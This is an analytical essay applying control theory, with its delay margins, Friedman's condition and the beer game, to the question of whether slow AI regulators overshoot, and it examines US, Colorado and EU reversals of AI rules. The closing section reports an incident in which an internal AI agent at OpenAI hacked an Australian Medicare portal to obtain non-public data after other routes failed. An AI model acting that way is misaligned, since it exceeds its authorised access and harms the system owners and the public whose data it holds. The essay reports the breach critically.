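Stability depends on the product of gain and delay, so a regulator that cannot shorten its delay can still lower its gain. With a delay of 24 months, the system returns smoothly to its target if the regulator removes no more than 1.5 per cent of the reported deviation each month, and swings more and more widely if it removes more than 6.5 per cent. With a delay of 80 months, the time from the proposal of the EU's AI Act to its first high-risk duties, these limits fall to about 0.5 and 2 per cent.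 The percentages show how weakly a very slow controller must act to remain stable, but they are not advice to the EU, which does not adjust its rules every month.

Wang shows that the fastest smooth return for a given delay comes when *bL* is exactly 1/e. The deviation then falls to 37 per cent of its size every *L* months. A regulator with a two-year delay therefore needs roughly two years for each such reduction, even with the best choice of gain. A stronger response would make the return erratic, and it would still be slow.

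A control loop's delay margin is the longest extra delay it can take before it becomes unstable. In an example from *Delay and delay margin*, multiplying the controller's gain by ten cuts the delay margin from about 3.5 seconds to 0.3. In the equation above, the same change would divide the delay limit by exactly ten. The drop in the example is closer to twelvefold because the higher gain also uses up some of the loop's other safety margin.

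*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) applies this mathematics to a regulator. In its model, some share of a population profits from behaviour that the regulator punishes, and the chance of punishment depends on how common the behaviour was some time ago. Near the point where the expected punishment cancels the profit, the model reduces to the same delayed equation, with the same limit of π/2. Heavier penalties, a more abrupt switch from tolerance to punishment, and a more evenly split population all increase the gain. An agency that ignores a practice for years and then cracks down on it can therefore tolerate less delay than one that responds in proportion to how common the practice is.

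Itkin also proves that when the delay passes the limit, the swings in his model settle into a steady cycle. The cycle's size is near zero just past the limit and increases with the delay. In the simplified equation the swings grow forever, but that equation holds only near the target. In practice, "unstable" would mean that the swings don't stop.

Stability also depends on whether the response arrives gradually or all at once. With a gradual lag of time constant *T*, the smooth return ends sooner than with a pure delay, when *bT* passes 1/4, a threshold that Haskovec gives. But the swings never grow, whatever the gain, because the equation becomes that of a weight on a spring with friction. Two equal gradual lags in a row can produce growing swings, but only if *b* times their combined length exceeds 4, compared with 1.57 for a pure delay. A duty that comes into force in stages should therefore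 be less destabilising than one that waits the same average time and then applies in full on a single day, as most of the AI Act's duties do.

### When the problem grows by itself

So far, the deviation has stayed constant when the regulator did nothing. Some processes correct themselves, as when companies fix faults because customers complain. Such a process remains stable if left alone, but a controller that reacts strongly and late can still destabilise it. In an example from *Delay and delay margin*, a self-correcting process is stable at any gain without delay, but a delay of 0.2 seconds limits the gain to about 8.4. In an exercise from the same notes, the feedback is so weak at every frequency that no delay can make the loop unstable.

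Control is much harder if the deviation feeds its own growth. Let it grow at a rate *p* for as long as nobody acts:

*dx/dt = p · x(t) − b · x(t − L)*

Doing nothing or very little is no longer safe, because if *b* is smaller than *p*, the problem grows faster than the regulator removes it, even with no delay. The gain now has a minimum as well as a maximum, and the maximum falls as the delay rises. The control-theory text *Stability Analysis* gives the formula linking the maximum gain to the delay. When *b* is three times *p*, the loop is stable for delays up to 0.44/*p*. When *b* is twice *p*, the limit is 0.60/*p*, and as *b* falls towards *p*, the limit approaches 1/*p*. For a problem that grows at 10 per cent a month, doubling about every seven months, this upper limit is ten months. With a longer delay, every gain is either too weak to stop the growth or too strong for the loop to be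 stable.

A controller that responds to how fast the deviation is changing, as well as to its size, can tolerate a longer delay of almost 2/*p*, or twenty months in this example. Control engineers listed whether a more sophisticated controller could do better among the field's open problems until Middleton and Miller (2007) published *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*. They proved that for a deviation that grows steadily at rate *p*, no linear time-invariant controller can have a delay margin above 2/*p*. Linear means that twice the deviation produces twice the response. Time-invariant means that the same history of reports produces the same response whenever it occurs. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) credits Middleton and Miller with the first results showing that such controllers have a limit.

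The proof in *Stability Analysis* replaces the delay with a simpler filter, which delays slow signals by 2/*α*. When *α* equals *p*, the filter blocks any signal that grows at rate *p*. No controller can then succeed, because it gets no information about the growth it has to stop. Any controller that works without a delay must therefore fail by the time the filter's lag reaches 2/*p*, and the proof shows that some true delay shorter than 2/*p* also makes it fail.

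The theorem applies when the exact delay is unknown, so one fixed controller has to keep the process stable at every delay from zero up to the limit. *Stability Analysis* describes controllers that predict the present from old data and can, in principle, stabilise the loop at any delay if the engineer knows the delay and the process perfectly. Regulators rarely have this knowledge. The EU postponed its first high-risk duties by sixteen months just days before they were due to apply, and nobody has a perfect model of AI development.

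In practice, the longest tolerable delay is shorter than 2/*p*. Middleton and Miller write that the controllers that come close to this limit are not meant for practical use, because a small error in the gain is enough to destabilise them. The limit is also lower if the process first moves the wrong way in response to a push, as might happen if announcing a ban made developers rush to release their models before it took effect. The limit falls towards zero as the speed of this wrong-way movement approaches the growth rate. Vehicles steered by the rear wheel have the same combination of problems. Karl Johan Åström, a control engineer at Lund University, describes a motorcycle with rear-wheel steering that the US Department of Transportation commissioned for safety, but that nobody could ride.

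### How much delay is comfortable?

A loop can be stable and still perform badly. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, measures this with sensitivity, which is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without. Sensitivity depends on how fast the disturbance varies. Below one, the controller helps. Above one, it amplifies the disturbance, and the peak value shows how bad the worst case is. For a process that grows at rate *p* and a delay of *L*,

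*peak sensitivity ≥ e^(pL)*

Åström requires *pL* to be below 0.33 for a controller to manage a process robustly. The peak can then be as low as 1.4. With that peak, the loop's gain could rise at least 3.5-fold before the loop became unstable.

Åström's example is balancing a stick on the hand. A stick of length *ℓ* falls away from the vertical at a rate *p = √(g/ℓ)*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A short stick therefore falls faster than a long one, which makes a pencil harder to balance than a broom. If *pL* must be below 0.33, where *L* is the delay in seconds, the stick must be at least about 100*L*² metres long. With a nerve delay of 0.07 seconds, a person should be able to balance a stick longer than about half a metre. A camera-based system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance one of 4 centimetres.

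Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use a longer human delay of 0.3 seconds, mostly for visual processing. They prove that the worst-case amplification of errors in what the person sees is also at least *e^(pL)*, whatever method the brain uses. For a light stick a metre and a half long, which their model treats as a weight one metre above the hand, *pL* is about 0.94 and the amplification is at least 2.6. This *pL* is far above Åström's 0.33, yet people do balance such sticks, with visible wobbling. His figure is therefore better read as the point where control stops being comfortable than as the point where it becomes impossible.

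A controller can shift some of the amplification elsewhere, but it can't remove it. Leong and Doyle compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when pushed down in another. A regulator that tightly controls slow trends may amplify shocks that come and go within a year or two.

Limits like these show when to stop looking for a better controller. The designers of the X-29, an experimental aircraft, spent heavily trying to reach a stability margin that a short calculation from its dynamics shows is unattainable. For such cases, Åström suggests adding sensors and actuators or redesigning the process itself. For a regulator, that would mean shortening the delay or slowing the growth of the problem, since better-written rules would not help.

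### The limits in doubling times

A quantity that grows at rate *p* doubles every *D = 0.693/p* months, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The hard limit of 2/*p* is therefore about 2.9 doubling times, and Åström's limit of 0.33/*p* is about half a doubling time.

His bound, *e^(pL)*, is the factor by which a quantity grows during the delay, because *p* is 0.693/*D* and so *e^(pL)* equals *2^(L/D)*. If a harm doubles while the regulator is responding, even the best possible controller has a peak sensitivity of at least 2, or at least 4 if the harm doubles twice.

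| Limit on the delay | In doubling times | Lowest possible peak sensitivity | Harm doubles every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åström's robust control, 0.33/*p* | 0.48 | 1.4 | 1.7 months | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| Response to size alone, 1/*p* | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.2 months | 10 months | 35 months |
| Any linear time-invariant controller, 2/*p* | 2.9 | 7.4 | 10.4 months | 20 months | 69 months |

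The 3.6 months is METR's current doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. If a harm grew that fast on its own, the eight months the EU took to pass the Digital Omnibus would be within the hard limit but more than four times Åström's limit. The AI Act's 80 months would exceed the hard limit even for a harm that doubled only every two years.

A regulator's delay limits how fast a harm can grow and still be controlled. A US agency that needs four years to make a rule stays within the hard limit only if the harm takes at least 17 months to double. It meets Åström's standard only if the harm takes more than eight years to double. The actual minimum doubling times are longer, because the four years are only part of the control latency.

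### When do these numbers apply?

The harm itself has to be self-amplifying, and a fast increase in AI capability does not make it so on its own. Harm would amplify itself if an AI agent earned money and used it to rent computers for more copies of itself, or if a criminal group put the proceeds of AI fraud into more fraud. A CV-sorting system that wrongly rejects a steady share of applicants does harm every month, but last month's rejections do not cause this month's. Its harm may grow as more employers buy it, but that growth is self-amplifying only if existing use attracts new buyers.

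*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "control lag" for when the interval between important changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to respond to them. The lag alone does not show that safeguards fail, because an existing restriction may already cover the change, or a developer may postpone deployment until a response is ready.

Suppose that capability grows for reasons unrelated to the harm and pushes the harm up from outside. The equation is then

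*dx/dt = −b · x(t − L) + c · 2^(t/D)*

where the last term is the push. Middleton and Miller's limit does not apply here, and the loop is stable if *bL* is below π/2, as before. The regulator still falls behind, however. The deviation ends up doubling every *D* months whatever the gain, and the delay divides the effective strength of the response by *2^(L/D)*. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a regulator that is a year late has about a tenth of the effect on this growth that a prompt one would have. Its lateness makes it weak, but does not make it a cause of instability. This seems to describe many AI harms better than self-amplification does, though for most of them nobody has measured which description is right.

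Developers withdraw faulty products, insurers raise premiums and courts award damages, often before an agency has acted. If these responses are strong enough, the process is stable without the agency. The relevant *p* is therefore the growth rate of the harm after everyone else has responded, which could be much lower than the growth rate of the technology, or negative.

Regulators aren't linear either. Many do nothing until a problem crosses some threshold, and all have a maximum response, such as a complete ban. If the harm is self-reinforcing, this limit makes the situation worse than the theorem implies. Suppose that a harm grows by 10 per cent a month and the regulator can remove at most 20 units a month. Once the harm passes 200 units, it grows faster than the regulator can remove it, so no later action will bring it back down. If the response also takes 21 months, the harm doubles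 about three times during the delay, so it has to start below about 25 units. However, no harm grows exponentially forever, because victims or money run out, and the linear equations become inaccurate before then.

The remaining condition is that the controller keeps the same response rule. Middleton and Miller note that controllers whose rule varies over time can achieve any delay margin, even for a self-amplifying process. But *Stability Analysis* calls the known method "not quite practical", because it depends on estimating the state of the process and predicting it within a finite time. A legislature also changes how it responds, such as after an election or a scandal. The theorem does not apply to a regulator like that, but these changes do not follow the method above, and there is no mathematical reason to expect them to make a long delay safer.

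## Do late institutions overshoot in practice?

Whether late regulators overshoot is an empirical question, and economists have argued about it longer than anyone else in government. Since the 1930s, governments have tried to smooth out booms and slumps using statistics that are months old and tools that take months more to work.

### Friedman's condition

The economist Milton Friedman doubted that these efforts helped. In *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability* (1951, reprinted 1953), he worked out how well timed a policy has to be to do more good than harm.

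Let *x* be how far national income would stray from its trend if the government did nothing, and let *y* be what the policy adds or takes away. Income then strays by *x + y*. Friedman measured instability by the variance, which is the average of the squared deviations. If *s* is the standard deviation of the disturbance *x*, *q* is the standard deviation of the policy's effect *y*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two, then

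*variance with the policy = s² + q² + 2ρsq*

Without the policy the variance is just *s²*. The policy therefore helps only if *q² + 2ρsq* is negative, which means

*ρ < −q/(2s)*

Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, give the condition that the correlation must be negative, and further below zero the stronger the policy is. It must be negative because the policy has to push income down when it is high and up when it is low.

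Suppose income typically strays by 10 units and the government's policy is equally strong, so *s* and *q* are both 10. The policy stabilizes income only if the correlation is below −0.5. At −0.4, the variance rises from 100 to 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the policy makes the economy less stable even though it pushes in the right direction more often than not.

If the government keeps the same poor timing but halves the strength of its policy, so that *q* is 5, the correlation only has to be below −0.25 to reduce the variance. At −0.4, the variance falls to 100 + 25 − 40 = 85. The best strength for this timing is 4, which lowers the variance to 84. In general, a policy can remove at most a share *ρ²* of the variance, which is 16 per cent here, so a badly timed policy achieves little even at its ideal strength.

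Friedman described three lags: the time officials take to recognise the need to act, the time they then take to act, and the time the action takes to have its effect. As Chatelain and Ralf point out, he discussed these lags only in words. The formula has no terms for them, so they affect its result only through the correlation.

If a disturbance follows a regular cycle and the policy is its mirror image but delayed, the correlation between the two rises from −1 with no delay to 0 at a quarter of a cycle and +1 at half a cycle. In a four-year business cycle, a full-strength policy therefore helps only if it is less than 8 months late. At half strength the limit is 10 months, and even the weakest policy does harm if it is more than 12 months late. At 24 months, a full-strength policy doubles the size of the swings.

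The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, presents the essay as showing that activist policies were likely to make the economy less stable. The inequality can't prove this, because it gives only the timing a policy needs. Economists need data to tell whether a particular government achieves that timing.

Friedman's result is also milder than the instability of a delayed control loop. In his set-up, a full-strength policy can at most double the economy's swings. The swings cannot keep growing because the government responds to what the economy would have done without the policy, and never to the effects of its own earlier mistakes.

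### Phillips's machine

A. W. H. Phillips, an electrical engineer from New Zealand who became an economist at the London School of Economics, modelled a government that reacts to the effects of its own actions. In 1949 he showed his colleagues a seven-foot machine in which coloured water ran through transparent pipes to represent income, saving, taxes and imports. According to American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009), one story has it that the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Governor of the Bank of England tried the controls and steered the model economy badly.

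In papers from 1954 and 1957, Phillips applied the three standard kinds of engineering control to economic policy. Proportional control responds to the current deviation. Integral control responds to the accumulated deviation, which removes small errors that would otherwise persist but tends to cause overshoot. Derivative control responds to how fast the deviation is changing, which damps swings. Phillips warned that some policies could look satisfactory when judged by where the economy ends up and still "cause a previously stable system to become unstable."

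A small example shows how. Suppose that without any policy, 80 per cent of each quarter's deviation carries over to the next, so a deviation of 100 shrinks to 80, 64 and 51. In Friedman's formula, the perfect policy cancels the deviation in full. But if the government cancels in full the deviation of the quarter before last, the sequence becomes

100, 80, −36, −109, −51, 68, 105

and the swings never die out. If the policy is any stronger, they grow. A government that offsets only 30 per cent of the old deviation gets 100, 80, 34, 3 and −8, which is better than doing nothing. Chatelain and Ralf make the general point against Friedman: a rule that works in a model without lags can destabilise a model that has them.

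### Are long lags a reason for caution?

*Stabilization Policy and Lags* (Cooper and Fischer, 1972) seems to contradict all this. It concludes that the longer the lags are, the more vigorously the government should act.

Their government responds to last quarter's output and to how much it changed from the quarter before. Its action has a small effect at once and more in later quarters. If the government knows the exact pattern of these lags, it can remove all the instability that carries over from the past, leaving only new shocks. Under the best policy, when half of each deviation carries over, the response to the level of output should be the same however slowly the policy works. The response to the change in output should equal that response multiplied by the policy's average lag. Lengthening the average lag from a quarter of a period to four periods therefore requires a response to changes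 sixteen times as strong.

The result depends mainly on the model's assumptions about lags. In the model, the lag is gradual, with no dead time, so the government always gets some effect immediately. A longer lag spreads the same total effect more thinly, and a stronger response only makes up for the dilution. The government also knows the lags exactly. Cooper and Fischer drop this last assumption in a second model, where the lags vary randomly from one period to the next. This uncertainty makes changes in output a poor guide to new shocks, so the best response to those changes is weaker. On their account, a government should be cautious because its lags are unpredictable, whatever their length.

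The EU AI Act has both kinds of lag. It has a long dead time, which Cooper and Fischer leave out, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties at the last minute, which is the kind of lag they say calls for restraint.

Cooper and Fischer also disagree with Friedman's eventual recommendation that the central bank increase the money supply at a fixed rate every year, whatever the economy was doing. In both of their models, a weak enough response to deviations always works better than this, as long as deviations tend to persist. But their economy has no cycles of its own, so a positive deviation last quarter always makes a positive one this quarter more likely. In an economy that swings regularly, an old enough report of a positive deviation suggests that the current one is negative.

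### What happened in real economies

The historical record is harder to interpret than the models. The US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker responded late but forcefully to the runaway inflation of the 1970s, and Chatelain and Ralf credit its active policy between 1979 and 1982 with ending that inflation. Their account fits the theory of a self-amplifying process, in which responding too weakly is as dangerous as responding too strongly. If the central bank raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, people spend more, and inflation rises further. The economist John Taylor's rule for setting rates therefore requires raising them by more than one percentage point for each point that inflation rises.

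Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, blamed overaggressive corrections for some of the 1970s stagflation (high inflation combined with a weak economy), which is close to claiming that a real institution overshot. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, argued that it had made the Depression of the 1930s longer and deeper by acting too timidly. Christopher Sims of Yale simulated modern policies in the 1930s economy and 1930s policies in the modern economy, and found that the swap made little difference. American Scientist reports all three views and describes the lack of agreement as unnerving.

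Economists still disagree about whether the Federal Reserve overshot, even with a century of monthly statistics, so the same question about AI regulators is unlikely to be settled soon. Research on economic policy shows that a government can make things worse by acting late, and under what conditions, but there is no undisputed case of a government doing so.

### The beer game

Laboratory experiments can settle questions that history cannot, because the experimenter knows what caused the disturbance. The best known is the beer distribution game. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; final version 1989) used it to study how people manage a process with delays.

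Four players run a supply chain for beer: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player receives an order from the player below, ships what it can from stock, and orders more from the player above. Orders and shipments both take time to move along the chain, so beer arrives about four weeks after a player orders it. Holding a case of beer costs 50 cents a week, and failing to supply one costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

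Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks. From week five until the game ends they order eight a week, and this increase is the only disturbance.

Sterman analysed eleven teams, totalling 44 people. At the peak, the average retailer ordered 15 cases a week, the wholesaler 19, the distributor 27 and the factory 32. Demand had risen by four cases a week, but the factory's orders rose by 28, seven times as much. Then the stock arrived in large quantities and orders collapsed. The average team spent about ten times what a simple, well-chosen ordering rule would have cost.

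The players' main mistake was to forget about beer already on its way. Suppose a player wants 12 cases in stock but has only 4, and so orders 8 extra. The next week nothing has arrived and the stock is still 4, so the player orders another 8. After four weeks of this, 32 extra cases are coming to fill a gap of 8, and the stock ends up 24 cases above target. Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions and found that the average player gave goods on order only about a third of the weight given to goods in stock.

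Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When asked to sketch customer demand, they drew large waves, although demand had risen once and then stayed constant. They had mistaken the effects of their own corrections for changes in demand.

The players' uncertainty about whether demand would keep rising probably does not fully explain why they ordered too much. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how demand would be distributed and removed the other ordinary business reasons for ordering erratically. Orders still swung more widely further up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Letting players see each other's stocks reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

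The beer game is the clearest evidence that people overshoot when their actions take time to work. Players order too much because they overlook beer they have ordered but not yet received. Legislators could make the same mistake with laws that have passed but do not yet apply. If they answer each new scandal with another bill before last year's law starts to apply, they may end up with several laws aimed at a problem that one would have solved.

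Legislators have some advantages over the players. They can look up which laws have passed but not yet taken effect, and they have months to make each decision and staff to advise them. But a player knows that an order for eight cases will eventually bring eight cases. Nobody knows in advance how far a law will change what AI developers do, so a legislator who remembers the pending law still has to guess how much of the problem it will remove.

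### When the regulated watch the regulator

Unlike beer in a supply chain, AI companies react to the people trying to control them, and may take more risks when enforcement is slack. Itkin, whose delayed equation for punishment has the same stability limit as the simple control loop, also simulated a regulated population that behaves this way.

The simulation has 240 software agents on a network of six communities. At each step, an agent chooses to be loyal, moderate or radical. Radical behaviour brings the highest reward but also the largest loss if the institution punishes it. The institution sees only an average of how radical the population was some steps ago. It bases the probability of punishment on that average, switching fairly abruptly from tolerance to crackdown.

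Itkin compares three kinds of agent. Fixed agents choose at random with constant probabilities and ignore the institution. Reactive agents follow the current alarm level and have no memory, so they turn radical as soon as the alarm is low. Learning agents use Q-learning, a standard method that continually updates an estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. A run counts as "runaway" if the radical share exceeds 40 per cent at any time in its second half. The table gives the share of runaway runs among the 50 for each combination.

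| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Without delay, every run with reactive agents is stable. With a delay of two steps, 90 per cent of runs are still stable, but with three steps, 62 per cent run away. These agents all become radical at once when the institution's alarm is low. The punishment comes several steps later, they all retreat, the alarm eventually falls, and the cycle begins again. "Runaway" here means a large swing, since the average radical share in the second half of these runs never exceeds 30 per cent.

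Agents that learn are much less sensitive to the delay than reactive agents, though one might expect them to exploit it better and so make things worse. Itkin's explanation is that a learning agent remembers past punishments and does not treat every quiet period as an opportunity. He concludes that reacting to outdated signals causes the instability, and that learning partly protects against it.

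The contrast is less clean than the headline figures suggest. Learning agents are stable in fewer than half of the runs even with no delay, so they have a source of instability that the reactive agents lack. They also pick an action at random 8 per cent of the time, and Itkin lists such randomness among the things that damp the swings, so memory may not account for all of the damping. Fixed agents are immune by design, because agents that ignore the institution cannot form a feedback loop with it.

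Two further experiments vary how the institution responds. In the first, with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, a gradual response produces runaway in 16 per cent of runs and a very abrupt one in 64 per cent, in line with the theory. In the second, Itkin lets the institution learn how hard to punish. Runaway falls from 32 to 20 per cent, a change small enough to be chance, while milder oscillation rises from 32 to 40 per cent. The learning institution may do no better because it still receives only old information.

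The model differs greatly from AI regulation. Its time steps do not correspond to any number of months. Itkin's agents learn about punishment only from an alarm signal and from being punished, whereas the handful of companies that develop the most capable AI systems employ lawyers who read a law years before it applies. His institution has one tool and is not subject to any court. The agents also cannot change the rules. Real companies lobby, and voters can replace the government, so a real rule can be reversed for reasons unrelated to delay.

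### Three reversals in AI regulation

Several governments have adopted AI rules and then withdrawn or postponed them, which could look like a controller correcting its overshoot. The United States has three prominent cases.

| Measure | Adopted | Reversed | Time between | Had its main duties begun? | Change of party in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | 15 months | Yes | Yes |
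| "Diffusion" rule on chip exports | Published 15 January 2025 | Withdrawal announced 13 May 2025 | 4 months | No, they were two days away | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024 | Postponed 28 August 2025 | 15 months | No | No |

A reversal is evidence of overshoot only if the original problem was already gone when the regulator relaxed the rule, perhaps because developers had fixed it themselves. Only in that case is relaxing the rule a correction. If a rule merely arrives too late, the problem remains, and repealing the rule does nothing to solve it.

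A new government may also simply want something else. Reversing a rule to suit a new target is not a sign of overshoot either.

### The executive order

Biden's executive order on AI came eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, which is fast for a government. It required the Commerce Department to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including safety test results. It also assigned federal agencies dozens of other tasks. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

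A change of government explains the repeal well. The Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 election platform, and it objected to the order's aims as well as its costs. There was no new evidence about AI risks in Trump's first week to prompt a correction. His administration also kept the government's AI testing institute, under a new name and with a different mission. That suggests officials still thought there was something to test for, but had changed their minds about what the government should do about it. Technology investors who disliked the order supported Trump's campaign, so lobbying may have helped put the promise in the platform.

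Internal documents could still support a different explanation. They might show that officials assessed the developers' reports and found that companies already tested more than the order required, which would have given officials grounds to think the rule was no longer needed. Repeal by a Democratic successor would also have been much better evidence of overshoot than repeal by a Republican.

Delay did matter in another way. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reporting a regular requirement, but the rule was not final when the administration changed. A two-year process that starts at a random time has an even chance of spanning a presidential inauguration. A four-year process, the average for the sixteen federal rules that congressional auditors traced, is certain to span one, and the presidency changed parties at each of the last three. A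 slow regulator is therefore more likely to have its target changed before it finishes. The result can look like a policy swing, but it isn't caused by acting on old information about AI.

### The diffusion rule

The diffusion rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips more or less freely, a group that included China and Russia could buy almost none, and most others faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The Biden administration published the rule five days before leaving office and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

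Because its main duties never applied, the rule is very unlikely to have pushed chip exports past any target. Companies might have cancelled orders in anticipation, and trade figures for those four months could show whether they did. But the department did not need to see the rule's effects to decide against it, and four months is very little time for a cycle of delay and correction to play out.

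The effects of lobbying and the change of government are harder to separate here. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, publicly attacked the rule before it was published. On the day of the announcement, Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on a trip that produced large agreements to sell chips to Gulf states, which were among the countries that faced limits under the rule. A new president who wanted to use chip sales in diplomacy had his own reasons to drop the rule, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in making those sales.

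The Trump administration's treatment of one Nvidia chip, the H20, shows that policy can swing without a long delay or an election. In April 2025 officials began to require licences for sales of the H20 to China, which effectively stopped those sales. In July they told Nvidia that they would grant the licences. The reversal came during trade negotiations with China and after Nvidia's chief executive had argued the case directly to Trump.

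To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need the department's estimates of chip smuggling from January and May 2025. If the estimates fell sharply, officials may have been responding to news about the problem. If the estimates stayed the same, officials had changed what they wanted or whom they listened to. Meeting records would help show whom they listened to, as would closely comparing Nvidia's requests with any replacement rule.

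### Colorado

Colorado's case is the most useful of the three because a change of government cannot explain why the state postponed its law. The same governor, Jared Polis, signed both the law and its postponement, and Democrats controlled the legislature throughout.

The law concerns AI systems that help to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or rent them a home. It requires developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators originally set it to apply from 1 February 2026, more than twenty months after Polis signed it. An attempt to amend it failed in May 2025. In August, Polis called a special session, mainly to address a state budget shortfall, and legislators used it to move the date to 30 June 2026. That gave them the entire next regular session to rewrite the law before it applied.

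The timing of the objections suggests that nothing learned in those fifteen months showed the law to be too strict. When Polis signed the law, he published a letter expressing reservations about its burden on the industry and about states regulating AI separately, and he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Businesses made much the same complaints in 2025. The objections therefore predated the delay, and a legislature able to pass the law and put it into force in a week would have faced them too.

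Lobbying and disagreement are the better explanation. Technology companies, employers, hospitals and schools pressed for changes, while consumer groups and unions wanted to keep the protections. The two sides could not agree on who should be liable when a system discriminates. Congress had also considered blocking state AI laws that summer, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. The long wait before the law applied may have helped its opponents by giving them time to organise, much as delay exposed the federal reporting rule to an election.

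The same test applies to later changes in the law. If legislators drop a duty because audits show that hiring systems have become fairer, they are responding to the process they set out to control. If they drop the duties that companies found most expensive, and nobody has measured discrimination in the meantime, the explanation is political. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties is a third case, because the technical standards needed to carry them out were late.

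### What an overshoot would look like

None of the three cases fits the description of overshoot. Two of the measures had not begun to apply, and nobody has shown that the third had made AI developers more careful than the government wanted. Complaints from companies are poor evidence of this, since a company has reason to complain about a costly rule whether or not it is still needed.

The absence of clear cases is also only weak evidence that AI regulators do not overshoot, because they have hardly had time to. At the threshold of instability, a regulator with a two-year delay takes eight years to complete one swing, and ChatGPT is four years old. With the EU AI Act's delay of 80 months, a swing would take more than 26 years.

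The timing of future swings should help separate the explanations. If governments overshoot because they are slow, slower governments should swing over longer periods, and cutting the delay should shorten the cycle. Swings that come from changes of government should follow the election calendar, however long the rules take to make. Lobbying by companies that want lower costs should mostly weaken the rules until an accident or a scandal prompts governments to tighten them.

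Such a comparison needs a record of the process as well as the rules. Sterman knew customers were buying eight cases a week throughout, so he could show that his players had caused the waves. The equivalent for AI would be regular measurements of the harm a rule is meant to reduce, starting before the rule applies and continuing after its repeal.

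## When is a slow regulator good enough, or better?

Nobody has shown that a late AI regulator overshot. Some writers doubt that lateness is much of a problem, arguing that AI spreads slowly enough for the law to keep up, that a regulator learns by waiting, or that slow procedures keep out bad rules.

### Use spreads more slowly than capability grows

A new AI model affects a hospital only after somebody has built a product on it, the hospital has bought the product, and the staff have changed how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three stages: inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also count electricity and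 the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is the health-software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which did much worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests.

If they are right, a regulator should set D in *2^(L/D)* to the doubling time of use rather than capability. During a four-year rulemaking, METR's time horizon would grow about 10,000-fold at its current rate. If the number of hospitals using a diagnostic tool doubles every two years, it would grow fourfold over the same four years, and a rule written for 50 hospitals would have to work for 200.

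Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply the argument to much stronger AI. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast society changes. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. The argument does not depend on capabilities improving more slowly, so METR's figures do not refute it.

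The drug example is also weak evidence about rules that arrive after a product does. Clinical trials slow the adoption of new drugs because regulators already require them, so slow adoption in medicine is evidence that a rule works when it is in force before the product arrives. Kapoor and colleagues also want to make drug testing faster, which may be a good idea but would remove some of the delay that their argument relies on.

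In a review on the website Jotwell, a legal scholar objects that the argument does not extend to laws on the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. The "nudification" apps that the EU banned in 2026 are an example, because they spread without any hospital or bank having to reorganise.

### A breach that needed no adoption

An AI system can cause some harms without having any customers. Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

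The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another government body, it hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, using an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half after that. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived, and 92 days after the breach. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His government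 plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, so this harm seems to have been small. But the speed of adoption did not limit it, and if the portal had held patient records, nobody could have made them private again.

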